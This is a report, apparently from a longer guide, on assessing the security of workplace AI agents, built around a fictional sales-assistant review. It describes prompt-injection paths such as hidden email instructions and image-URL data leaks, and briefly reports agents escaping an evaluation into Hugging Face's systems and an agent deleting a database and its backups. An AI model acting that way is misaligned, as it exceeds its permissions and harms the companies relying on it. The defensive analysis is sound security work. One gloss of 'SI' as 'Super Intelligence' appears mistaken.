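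Survey results about concern over agents depend heavily on wording. Darktrace, a security vendor, asked more than 1,500 security leaders about agents for its *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*. Rework cites the survey as finding that 76% of security professionals are worried about the implications of agents and that 47% of security executives are very or extremely concerned. A Cloud Security Alliance post, apparently about the same survey, has 92% "concerned" in its title.

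The investment firm a16z surveyed 100 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees, and 87% expected their security budgets to rise (Trent, 2026, *The New Security Agenda*). They cited attackers' use of AI and their own companies' AI deployments. Larger budgets would benefit the sponsors of the other surveys, but the expected increase isn't evidence that attacks on agents have increased.

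### Agents and other non-human identities

Many of the largest figures describe non-human identities in general. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), based on a survey of 2,930 security leaders, reports that machine identities outnumber human ones by 109 to 1. TechRadar's *AI agents are fuelling an identity and security crisis for organizations* cites 82 to 1 from the data security firm Rubrik. SecurityBuzz's *Why AI Agents Are Outrunning Enterprise Security Controls* cites 92 to 1 from Keeper Security, whose report draws on a survey of 109 people at a conference.

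AI agents can't account for much of these ratios, although all three articles mention them prominently. At 109 to 1, a company with 100 employees has 10,900 machine identities. Even if every employee had five agents, each with its own account, agents would make up less than 5% of the total. Palo Alto Networks expects the number of agents to grow by 85% in a year, which would add about 4% to the example company's total. The other machine identities are ordinary service accounts, keys and certificates, most of which would exist without language models.

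A theft that involves a non-human identity may have nothing to do with an agent. ASIS International describes a different Sophos study, on identity security, in which weak management of non-human identities was the second most common reason for a breach. Other reasons include poor visibility into the permissions of external applications (35.7%), weak management of contractors' identities (31.4%) and malicious insiders (26.7%). The shares of the listed reasons add up to well over 100%, so respondents could evidently give several reasons for one breach. Palo Alto Networks found that nine in ten organisations had a successful "identity-related breach" within 12 months, but that category is even broader, since it includes employees' stolen passwords.

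Headlines tend to drop these distinctions. Jones (2026) is titled *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents*, but it summarises a report warning that non-human identities, the broader category that includes agents, are growing faster than existing systems can track.

The title of Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* (2026) is wrong. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed more than 500 professionals, and 76% of organisations reported some growth in non-human identities (NHIs), which could mean adding a single service account. SANS also found that 74% of organisations use "AI agents or automations" that need credentials, a category that includes both AI agents like Dana's assistant and the kind of script that companies have run for decades.

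SANS also found that 92% of organisations do not replace their machine credentials every 90 days, partly because they fear breaking something. This finding is more useful to a security team than the previous one. It does not measure attacks, but it means a thief who steals an agent's key can often use it for months. SANS also has less to gain from the finding than a firm that sells software for replacing keys.

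### The claim about one in eight breaches

The widely repeated claim that one in eight breaches now involves an AI agent has no clear primary source, and neither of the large studies supports it. Verizon's categories don't identify agents, so they can't be used to count such breaches. IBM's figure is one in five, but it covers attacks on AI models and applications of all kinds.

A source for the claim would also have to define "involves". The Drift thefts involved an AI chat product, although no one attacked its model. These thefts could make up a large share of a year's total if an analyst counted each of the hundreds of affected organisations as an agent breach, but would add nothing if the analyst counted only cases in which an attacker steered an agent. Companies shouldn't use the figure in a risk assessment until its sample, period and definition are known.

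### Sprague and Thuen on 2026

Late in 2026, two security executives assessed the year in IT Brew's *In 2026, AI dominated cybersecurity*. One was Kara Sprague, chief executive of HackerOne, which pays outside researchers to find flaws in its customers' software. She felt "pretty safe arguing" that technology overall was less secure than a year earlier. She argued that companies were quickly deploying AI-written code and agents, both less secure than they should be, on top of older software whose many flaws attackers could now find faster with AI.

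Corey Thuen, founder of the log-analysis firm Gravwell, thought a lot of the stories about AI "going rogue" and hacking things were "marketing hype". But he also said that "we're in trouble" and that predictions of AI-assisted attacks and social engineering had come true.

The two judgements are compatible, because Sprague is talking about how many weaknesses companies have and Thuen about how people describe particular incidents. Verizon's data partly support Sprague on older software. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43. But they also had about 50% more of these flaws to fix, and none of these figures measure the security of agents. Sprague gives no figures on agents and relies on her considerable experience.

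Thuen is right that marketing claims often go beyond the evidence, as the treatment of Verizon's one remark shows. He is less persuasive if he means that agents don't break out of their limits. Trent describes a real case in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That case doesn't show how often criminals take over office assistants, because the agents were the attackers.

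Thuen also complains that AI providers won't give companies logs of what the AI did or the prompts that employees sent, so companies have to keep their own records. He has a commercial interest in saying this because he sells log analysis, and some products record more than others. But a company that can't recover the prompts behind a leak will often have to guess at the cause when it answers a survey, which makes the statistics less reliable.

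Arvind Parthasarathi, whose firm CYGNVS helps companies respond to incidents, told Higgins of IT Brew that agents had led to a spike in incidents, but he gave no figures. In his example, which requires no attacker, an agent opens an employee database and the company then has to work out whose data the agent read and which regulators to notify.

### Frequency and cost

Attacks on AI products with access to company data do happen outside laboratories, and the Drift thefts are the clearest case. IBM's respondents also attributed losses to prompt injection, so some prompt injection attacks have apparently succeeded against real companies, although the best-documented examples are still researchers' demonstrations.

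Nobody knows how often attackers compromise a typical workplace agent. Calculating a rate would require the number of successful attacks, the number of agents exposed to them and the length of time. Breach studies can make agents look more dangerous than they are because they leave out agents that nobody attacked. Surveys can have the opposite effect because they miss attacks that went unnoticed, but these errors don't cancel out. The data also can't show whether attackers are more likely to target an agent than the employee account it uses, since nobody has published rates for both at the same companies.

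Forrester, a research firm, predicted in 2025 that an agent deployment would cause a publicly disclosed breach by the end of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's article on the SANS survey. Predicting a single case suggests that Forrester did not think such breaches were already common. The Vercel intrusion may not fulfill the prediction, because although it began with a token from an AI office product, no published account describes a decision by the product's model as the cause.

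The figures on cost are firmer but also have weaknesses. IBM puts the average loss from a prompt injection incident at $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches, but the $900,000 difference is not a measure of what an agent adds to the cost of a breach. At most about 120 of the 602 organisations reported any attack on AI, and prompt injection was only one type, so a few very expensive cases could have raised the average considerably. Companies with AI applications worth attacking may also be larger than the rest, and their breaches would then cost more anyway.

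The expected loss depends much more on the unknown frequency of successful attacks than on their uncertain cost. If the manufacturer accepts IBM's average cost and assumes a 0.1% chance of a successful attack each year, the expected annual loss is about $5,900. At 10%, it is about $589,000. The published data don't rule out either figure for Dana's assistant.

The companies that host assistants could narrow this range by publishing their own data. A large vendor knows how many agents it runs, what they are connected to, how many injected instructions its filters caught and how many customers later reported a theft. It could report those numbers by type of agent, as some developers already do with test results for their models, although a vendor with bad numbers would have an obvious reason to withhold them.

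## How security professionals assess a proposed deployment

The manufacturer's security reviewer has to decide whether to approve the sales assistant without knowing how often attackers compromise agents like it. The reviewer can still find out what the assistant would be able to do, who could influence it and what would stop it if it followed a stranger's instructions. A careful review would change several parts of the assistant described so far, which is the version the sales director asked for.

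### Finding the agents a company already has

Security professionals first check which agents are already running, since some may be doing part of the proposed job. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) reports that many organisations had agents in use that their IT and security teams did not know about. Keren Katz makes the same claim in a press release from OWASP, a non-profit security community known for its lists of software risks, but neither source gives a count. Katz also works for Tenable, which sells tools for finding security weaknesses.

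The best place to look for shadow agents is the identity provider's record of consents, which lists the outside applications that employees have allowed to access their mailboxes and files. Checking that list regularly might have caught the "Allow All" grant at Vercel. But an agent that works through a browser where the employee is already logged in, as Cowork did in DTEX's tests, may leave no consent record. To find such agents, the reviewer needs a list of the software and browser extensions on company laptops, or has to ask employees, who will answer more honestly if they don't expect punishment.

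Orphaned agents are those that still run, or still have working credentials, after their project has ended or their owner has left. A search for unused credentials finds the ones that have stopped running, such as the forgotten prototype that let an intruder into Klue. It misses an agent that still produces a nightly report for a team that no longer exists, because that agent's credentials are still in use. The reviewer therefore has to match every active credential to a current employee who is responsible for it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend keeping a register of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent that isn't on it. The last step is effective, but it will probably also stop a few jobs that people still need.

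Suppose the reviewer finds two agents in the sales department. One is a pilot from last year's trade fair that still has a key to the customer database, so the reviewer revokes the key. The other is an AI mail assistant that an account manager connected in March, with permission to send email. This one is harder to handle because the manager uses it every day. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards less governed tools. If the reviewer refuses the sales assistant, employees may set up several private ones, so the reviewer should compare the proposal with that outcome as well as with having no agent.

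### Recording the owner, the access and the destinations

Next, the reviewer names an owner, who is accountable for the agent and can switch it off. For the sales assistant, this should be the sales director. The administrator who sets it up knows how it works, but the director can judge whether another connector would be useful enough to the team to justify the risk. Naming a deputy helps ensure that the assistant still has an owner when the director changes jobs.

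The co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the inventory should also record which model each agent runs on. This is useful because Anthropic's published success rates for prompt injection differed tenfold between models, and a vendor can replace the model without visibly changing the product.

The list of data and permissions should cover what each token allows as well as what the connector's menu shows, because someone who steals the token can bypass the menu. Assessors then list the outside destinations that could receive data. The sales assistant sends data to its vendor's servers and the model's host, and perhaps to any web address from which its chat window loads an image.

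The reviewer also needs to know where people outside the company can add text. Strangers can send Dana emails and calendar invitations, and customers can share files with her. The manufacturer's website enquiry form also writes directly to the customer database, so a system that everybody thinks of as internal contains text from anyone who fills in the form.

OpenAI recommends reviewing permissions both individually and in combination. For example, access to the pricing file and a chat window that loads outside images are each fairly harmless alone, but together they recreate the weakness behind EchoLeak. Five connectors make 10 pairs and ten make 45, which is a good reason to refuse any connector without a clear use. An update can also add a write action to a connector that was read-only when the reviewer approved it, so OpenAI advises keeping new actions switched off until the connector's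 owner has reviewed them.

### From a stranger's text to a consequential action

The main part of the assessment is threat modelling, or working out in advance how an attack would proceed. In OpenAI's method, assessors trace each path from untrusted text to an effect that matters, then find an independent boundary that limits that effect.

In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and draft a change. A file in the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. Instructions to the model are a weak defence here. A repository rule that rejects unapproved packages applies regardless of the model's output, and the agent's credentials don't let it merge its own changes. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but these controls keep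 the harm from reaching production.

One simple way to test a check is to assume that the model does what the attacker wants. A standing instruction never to reveal prices fails this test, because it works only if the model follows it. The mail service's block on sending passes, because the service enforces it and the assistant's token doesn't include permission to send. BodySnatcher's confirmation step failed because the attacker could answer it. Dana's review of drafts falls in between. She decides for herself, but an attacker may have shaped the text she reads, and by the thirtieth draft of the week she may be reading quickly.

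Many of the companies that advised the US government on agent security, including Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike, argued for at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. They were responding to a January 2026 request for comments from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidelines. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises more than 80 replies for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. Two research organisations cited adaptive attacks that got past defences more than 90% of the time. Anthropic's later results for Opus 5 are far better, so the 90% figure shouldn't be applied to every model. The advantage of a rule outside the model is that a company doesn't need to know which figure applies to its model.

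### The decision on the sales assistant

The reviewer's findings for the manufacturer might look like this:

| Path | Possible harm | Existing check | Remaining risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes the assistant put the lowest price into the web address of a picture | An outsider learns the price | None that the vendor has demonstrated | High, and the company can't undo it | Restrict: no launch until the vendor blocks outside pictures |
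| An email makes the assistant put the price into a draft reply | Dana sends it to the buyer | Dana reads every draft | Moderate, because she may miss one figure | Approve, after tests with planted emails |
| A calendar invitation makes the assistant write a false note about a customer | A colleague offers the wrong terms | The database blocks deletion and bulk export, but accepts notes | Moderate, because staff can correct notes they can find | Approve if the database labels the assistant's notes |
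| A thief steals the assistant's tokens from its vendor | The thief reads Dana's mail, files and customer records directly | Limits on what each token allows | High, and mostly outside the manufacturer's control | Restrict: accept tokens only from the vendor's network addresses |
| Text from the website's enquiry form enters the Monday report | False or confidential data appears in the team channel | None, because the report posts without approval | High | Refuse |

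A model can easily recognise an email that contains only an attack, so the tests in the second row should follow OpenAI's recommendation to put the harmful instructions inside otherwise useful material. The reviewer could hide a request for the lowest price in a realistic enquiry about pallets, send it to Dana during a normal week and see whether the price reaches her outbox. If it does, Dana's review isn't enough, and the reviewer should remove the assistant's access to the pricing file.

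The reviewers therefore approve the assistant with restrictions and reject the Monday report. The approval should end if the assistant gets a new connector, more data or more freedom to act, since any of these can create an attack path that isn't in the table.

### Narrowing the Monday report

The reviewer rejected the Monday report because its service account could read every customer record in the region, including the free-text notes. A stranger could type an instruction into the enquiry form and make the report reveal another customer's confidential terms to everyone in the channel, including the contractor.

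The report only has to show which deals are open, so the director narrows the request. The new account can read each open deal's number, stage, value, expected closing date and account manager, but not notes, contracts or contact details. The report goes to a channel that the contractor isn't in, and the account can post only there.

Outsiders can't write to any of the five fields, so attackers can no longer reach the agent through the enquiry form. If something still goes wrong, the worst likely result is that people see a wrong figure and can look up the right one. The reviewer approves this version. Anyone who wants to know which customer a deal belongs to can open the deal in the database, which will check that person's own permissions.

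The company loses what the director wanted most, the reasons deals stall, because those are in the notes. Each account manager can ask the delegated assistant about their own customers, but nobody gets the regional picture automatically. The narrowed report is also so simple that an ordinary script could produce it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise companies to consider such alternatives and to ask whether a repetitive task needs doing at all.

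### The joint government guidance

Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which they released on 1 May 2026. Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is Canada's own edition, which followed in July. The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs, or from letting somebody else borrow that access.
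- Design and configuration risks come from poor set-up. For example, a system may check an agent's permissions once at start-up and rely on that answer after circumstances have changed.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or when somebody manipulates it. In the agencies' example, an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both.
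- Structural risks come from the links between agents, tools and data, which can turn one fault into many.
- Accountability risks arise when a company can't work out which agent, person or design choice caused an action.

The agencies illustrate privilege risk with a procurement agent that an attacker reaches through a low-risk tool. The company in the scenario had reviewed the agent's permissions only at launch, and other agents had come to trust its output. A reviewer who repeated the assessment when the company added the tool would have found a path from the tool to a payment with no independent check.

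The agencies say that the information gathered in agents makes them "an attractive target for malicious actors". This supports the argument that agents are high-value targets, but the agencies illustrate their categories of risk with scenarios and give no figures for attacks. Much of their list also concerns harm that can happen without an attacker.

Their most quoted advice is probably that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out Dana's assistant, which reads customer records and a confidential price list, as well as most finance and recruitment agents, whose work is handling sensitive data.

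The rest of the document is hard to reconcile with such a strict reading. The agencies recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which companies would hardly need if they gave agents only low-stakes work. Their conclusion is also softer, advising companies to deploy agents in stages, "beginning with" low-risk tasks. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and one of the authors, left the restriction out of its announcement and told companies not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. The advice makes most sense as a starting point that a company should move beyond only with evidence. The agencies attribute their caution to current security practices and tests being immature.

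The agencies start there partly because their job is to protect government systems and critical infrastructure, where a failure could interrupt a power supply. A manufacturer with less at stake can reasonably accept more risk.

### OpenAI's guide and sensitive work

OpenAI aims for "governed agent autonomy", in which agents do increasingly consequential work within enforced limits. Its examples include an agent that processes invoices and another that summarises customers' cases, which may contain sensitive records. OpenAI tells companies using agents for such work to find out what the agent can do without further approval, and to put independent checks before actions such as sending funds, changing records or contacting customers.

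Before a company gives an agent more access, it goes through what OpenAI calls an expansion gate, writing down how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval. Dana's assistant would have to go through this gate before it could send mail. The reviewer would look at what happened to the planted emails, and would probably refuse as long as Dana is the only safeguard keeping the pricing file from a buyer.

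OpenAI earns more when companies give agents more work, so its view that agents can do sensitive work safely deserves some suspicion. Its method is still useful, because a reviewer who follows it honestly will refuse some deployments, such as the Monday report. But the method leaves a good deal to the company's judgement. OpenAI doesn't specify how much evidence is enough to approve a deployment, so a sales director under pressure and a cautious reviewer could reach different decisions and both claim to have followed the guide.

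### OWASP's list of ten risks

OWASP (2025) published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December 2025, after work by more than 100 contributors. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce the ten risks and name a case for six of them. A reviewer can use the list to look for paths that the first assessment missed:

| Risk | Case named | Relevance to the sales assistant |
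|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak | A hidden instruction in an email |
| Tool misuse | Amazon Q | False notes through a permitted tool |
| Identity and privilege abuse | None | Stolen tokens |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP exploit | A harmful connector update |
| Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT | None, because it can't run code |
| Memory and context poisoning | Gemini memory attack | A false rule that it saves |
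| Insecure communication between agents | None | None, because it works alone |
| Cascading failures | None | A false note that colleagues' assistants repeat |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | None | A polished draft that Dana approves too quickly |
| Rogue agents | Replit | An unrequested change to a customer's record |

The exercise helps the reviewer find at least two problems missing from the first table, the saved rule and the connector update. It helps less in deciding which of the ten to deal with first, because that depends on what the company has connected to the agent.

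Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten items on their list "are not theoretical risks" but the experience of the first companies to adopt agents. This is too strong for the list as a whole, because EchoLeak, their first case, has no reported victim, and four of the risks have no named case. Their view that all ten could plausibly happen is better supported.

OWASP publishes the list for free, but many of the people who worked on it are employed by companies with products to sell. The expert reviewers included people from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, Oracle and the agent security firm Zenity, as well as a NIST researcher and Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute. With so many competitors involved, the list is unlikely to favour one product, though those competitors all benefit if companies take agent security seriously.

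### What companies told NIST

NIST invited comments through its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) and plans to use them for voluntary guidelines. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that agents present new security threats, that worries about these threats hold back adoption, and that basic security practices are still relevant but need adapting.

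Both sides of the debate about inherited risk can cite this result. It summarizes the opinions of people who chose to write to NIST, many of whom sell agents or agent security. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one for agents. Extending them is also cheaper for companies that already follow them.

Commercial interests are clearest in the comments on identity. Okta and several other companies want agents to have their own verifiable identities, and some promote their own designs. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that the company whose design becomes the standard would gain a lasting advantage. They add that a voluntary standard can become hard to avoid once courts use it to judge negligence and insurers use it to set terms. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, warns that overly prescriptive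 rules could hold back useful agents without making anyone much safer.

The agencies, OpenAI, OWASP and most of NIST's commenters agree that companies should limit each agent's access, treat what it reads as untrusted, and apply stronger checks to actions with serious consequences. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent endorsements would be, because the agencies refer readers to OWASP's material for threat modelling, and OpenAI cites both OWASP's list and NIST's analysis.

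The sources differ mainly on whether agents should do sensitive work. The agencies would keep agents away from it, at least at first, while OpenAI would allow it where an independent control limits the damage. OWASP's list describes what can go wrong and leaves the decision to the company. NIST's analysis reports other people's views. Several companies, including ServiceNow and Docusign, told NIST that human oversight should increase with the stakes. *Agent Security RFI*, also submitted to NIST, warns that without mature frameworks, adoption will either stall through excessive caution or continue unchecked until a serious breach. Chris Harris of DTEX, a monitoring vendor, accepts some of the risk of a breach, saying in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* that "we have to take the risk to a certain extent".

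### Why professionals disagree about scoring

Security teams traditionally score a risk by combining its likelihood with its impact. For agents, the likelihood is mostly guesswork. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from an association of AI developers, says agents "remain challenging to evaluate" for security weaknesses. The Five Eyes agencies add that test results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. Surveys don't supply the likelihood either, including one by the Cloud Security Alliance, cited by IT Brew, in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one incident related to agents.

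Some professionals rank deployments by the worst outcome an agent could cause. OpenAI's checklist similarly ranks them by effective blast radius and how hard the effects are to reverse. Others prefer to rank deployments by expected loss. The Five Eyes agencies combine the two and classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they give no formula.

Ranking agents by expected loss instead of worst outcome can change which one a company reviews first. Suppose a successful attack on the sales assistant would cost $2 million and has an annual probability between 0.1% and 10%, which gives an expected loss between $2,000 and $200,000. A public chatbot that occasionally promises customers a wrong discount has a worst loss of $50,000 and a probability between 20% and 50%, so its expected loss is between $10,000 and $25,000. Ranking by worst outcome puts the assistant first. Ranking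 by expected loss puts it first if the probability of a successful attack is above 1.25% and second if it is below 0.5%, and nobody knows which is true.

Past attacks may also become a worse guide to future ones. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers used to be scarce and so concentrated on valuable targets. Attackers' AI agents can now examine an obscure company's old and forgotten systems just as closely. If he is right, a company that nobody has attacked can't conclude much from its record, which favours ranking by outcome.

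An AI agent can also cause serious damage without an attacker. According to IT Brew, an agent at the software company PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database along with its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. An assessor could easily have rated this agent as safe because an attack seemed unlikely. Asking what it could destroy would have revealed the risk to the backups.

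But ranking by worst outcome ignores likelihood, which is a serious weakness. Almost any agent that can read a mailbox could in theory leak something disastrous, so a company with 50 such agents may give them all the top rating and not know which to secure first. The ranking also undervalues controls that make an attack much rarer but still possible. And a finance director choosing between securing agents and replacing old servers needs at least a rough estimate of how likely an attack is.

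A reviewer can often avoid arguing over how likely a leak is by checking whether any plausible estimate would change the decision. No plausible estimate would change the decision to block outside pictures, because a leak would be serious and blocking them has almost no downside. The pricing file is a harder decision because Dana's briefings are noticeably worse without it. The reviewer has to decide whether a leak is likely enough to justify removing access, and two competent reviewers could disagree.

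## Which controls limit the damage, and what they cost

The reviewer's hardest decision is whether to let Dana's assistant open the pricing file. It would be easier if the assistant had access to the file only while Dana was working on a price. Several controls for agents are designed to do something similar. Each stops only part of an attack, and most make the agent slower, less capable or more expensive to run.

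### A separate identity for the agent

Giving the assistant its own identity makes an incident easier to trace and contain, though it doesn't stop a malicious email from hijacking the assistant. It also lets a system apply different rules to the assistant and its user. For example, the system can let Dana export a customer list but refuse the same request from her assistant.

Giving every agent its own identity mostly adds administrative work, since someone has to create, review and eventually remove each one. South warns that vendors may each build their own identity system, so one agent could need dozens of identities. SPIFFE, an existing standard for software identities, replaces permanent keys with short-lived ones that it renews automatically, but it requires control of the infrastructure, and Dana's assistant runs on its vendor's servers. An agent that works through Dana's logged-in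 browser bypasses these identity controls, because the website attributes its actions to Dana.

Standards bodies are still working out how to identify agents and authorize what they do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies. The draft lists standards under consideration, including OAuth and SPIFFE, but makes no recommendations. Its questions include how a company can establish least privilege when it can't fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how to judge the sensitivity of data an agent has combined from several places.

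*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE has published a summary of them and is still collecting views before it writes a project description (*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*; "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). In a post based on the comments, NIST says that many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades. This supports the view that agents inherit old weaknesses, at least in identity.

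### One token exchange, step by step

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange is an existing standard for swapping one token for another with fewer permissions. The manufacturer could combine it with the task tokens that OpenAI describes. Dana's request for a briefing on the freight company would then go like this, with times chosen for illustration:

1. Dana logs in and types her request. The agent platform creates a task and obtains a task token, which identifies Dana as the user and the assistant as the agent. It covers reading her calendar, mail, files and customer records to prepare for a meeting, and lasts 30 minutes.
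2. The model asks for the freight company's record. The harness sends the task token to the company's authorization server, the service that issues tokens, along with proof of the assistant's own identity. It requests permission to read that one record.
3. The server checks that the task is still open, that the right agent is asking, that Dana may read the record and that the request fits the task. It issues a new token that works only at the customer database, only for reading that record and only for five minutes.
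4. The harness attaches the new token to its call, without showing it to the model. The database checks the token, returns the record and logs both Dana and the assistant.
5. The token expires. To open the pricing file, the harness has to go back to the server and ask again.

Someone who steals the five-minute token gets one customer record, whereas someone who steals a refresh token could open Dana's mail and files for months. For more protection, the company can use tokens that work only for the software that received them. South notes that a security profile for bank transfers and similar transactions already requires such tokens.

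The token exchange does much less against prompt injection. If the buyer's email contains an instruction to open the pricing file and the assistant follows it, the server receives a request that looks reasonable, because preparing for a renewal meeting may well involve prices. An attacker who controls the harness can keep requesting new tokens until the task ends.

Each exchange also adds a delay. If Dana's briefing needs six exchanges at a tenth of a second each, she waits about half a second longer, which she would hardly notice. An agent that makes thousands of calls would lose several minutes. South describes token formats called Biscuits and Macaroons that let an agent narrow a token's permissions without contacting the server, but cancelling all the copies is then hard. Limiting how many times each token can be used would at least cap the damage.

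Long jobs are a more serious problem. An agent that arranges equipment, accounts and benefits for a new employee may work for weeks, so South suggests giving it a lasting identity of its own. South acknowledges that this identity is "a high-value target", because an attacker who takes it over could act in several systems for a long time.

### Choosing permissions for each task

The exchange depends on the server knowing what a task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes working this out before the agent starts. The agent would receive a permission only if it meets three conditions:

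- **The role allows it.** A fixed list for each department sets the upper limit.
- **The task needs it.** A separate model, the classifier, reads the employee's request and predicts the necessary permissions. It has to be more confident before it grants a risky one.
- **It does not complete a forbidden combination.** In Noyan's example company, an agent that can query the database can't also send outside email or make web requests.

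The agent has no part in these decisions, so a hijacked agent can't request more access. But an attacker can mislead the classifier by influencing the request it reads, perhaps by getting Dana to paste text into it. The agent could then receive everything her role allows, except the forbidden combinations.

Noyan has not yet trained the classifier or tested the full design. The paper's main contribution is a dataset for both tasks, with 600 invented requests from employees at a fictional software company with six departments. A language model wrote the requests from the company's policy without seeing the list of 15 possible permissions. In a separate step, a model labelled each request with the fewest permissions it needed.

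One expert then labelled 60 of the requests without seeing the model's answers. The expert's labels differed from the model's on 20 of 688 yes-or-no decisions. After a second look, the expert attributed 10 of the differences to human error and 8 to the model, and left 2 undecided.

| Measure | Before the second look | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded permissions that the model granted | 1.3% | 0.2% |
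| Needed permissions that the model withheld | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Requests with every permission right | 68.3% | 85.0% |

The last row matters most to employees, because one missing permission can stop a job. If a classifier made mistakes on 15% of requests, an employee who made 20 requests a day would run into about three mistakes, mostly missing permissions. The true figure could easily be worse, because these error rates come from labelling synthetic requests, and the same person produced the human labels and settled the disagreements.

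Noyan also used the requests to test the company's policy. At first, 46 of them needed a permission that the department's limit excluded, and revisions to the policy reduced this to 3. The test is useful for finding gaps, but the 93% drop doesn't measure an improvement in security, because a company could reduce the count to zero by allowing everything. Three of the five changes gave departments more permissions, and one of these let three more departments read email, which is how text from strangers reaches the agents.

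The design also has trouble with tasks that turn out to need more access than expected. An engineering agent may start by reading a support ticket and then find that it needs the source code. Granting code access in advance is too permissive, but withholding it stops the work. Noyan suggests that a company can first run the system in an observe-only mode, which logs the calls it would have refused without blocking them. The manufacturer could use this to find out how often Dana would be interrupted, though it would have no extra protection in the meantime.

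### Making an agent pay for extra access

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes permissions that change during a task. An agent starts with a small set and can temporarily add others within limits set by its owner. Each added permission expires and uses up part of a budget that refills over time. The model can see how much of the budget each permission uses and can return permissions early, but separate software enforces the limits regardless of what the model does.

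The price per minute is *s* × Σ(*h* × *w*), where the sum covers every borrowed permission. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination.

The main forbidden combination follows Meta's "rule of two". A session may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that sends data out or changes something. The value of *s* is 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5 if the session has one of these and 1/(1 − 2/3) = 3 if it has two. The software refuses the third at any price. It still refuses after the agent returns the permission it used to read the data, because the data is still in the agent's context.

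Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that has a budget of 600 units, refilled at 5 units a minute. To repair a program, the agent first borrows read access, then adds write access for six minutes and returns both, which uses 93 units in total. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

Later, a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets temporary access to eight private repositories, one after another, before its budget runs out. Each uses more of the budget than the last, and the agent holds access to each for 11 to 18 minutes. It never gets permission to publish, because that would complete the forbidden combination. This simple rule prevents the leak, while the more elaborate budget system only limits how much private code the agent can read.

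This was a short simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the idea, so it doesn't measure how well the system works. Nobody knows whether models would respond sensibly to the prices. They do seem to need some incentive to avoid unnecessarily powerful tools. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose such a tool more than 30% of the time. A hijacked agent could also spend the whole budget and leave its user unable to work.

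The rule of two would create extra work for Dana. Once her assistant had read the buyer's email and the pricing file, it couldn't add a note to the customer database, because that would change the data. She would have to write the note herself or approve an exception.

### Splitting access between agents

The manufacturer could also split the work between two agents, one that reads Dana's mail but no private files and another that reads the pricing file but no mail. An instruction hidden in an email would then reach an agent that can't read the pricing file, and anyone who stole one agent's token could access less.

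The weak point is any exchange between the agents. If the mail agent sends a summary to the pricing agent, the summary can carry a hidden instruction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines this problem in a system where an orchestrator, an agent that coordinates others, works with a database agent. Injected text reaches both through their tool results. Starting a new session doesn't help if the new agent receives the same material, and splitting the work doesn't help much if both agents share a credential.

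If the manufacturer blocks all exchange, Dana gets two partial briefings and has to combine them herself, which is the work she wanted the assistant to do. Splitting creates much less extra work when the tasks are mostly unrelated. The Monday report, for example, is just as good without access to Dana's mailbox.

### Keeping outside text from choosing actions

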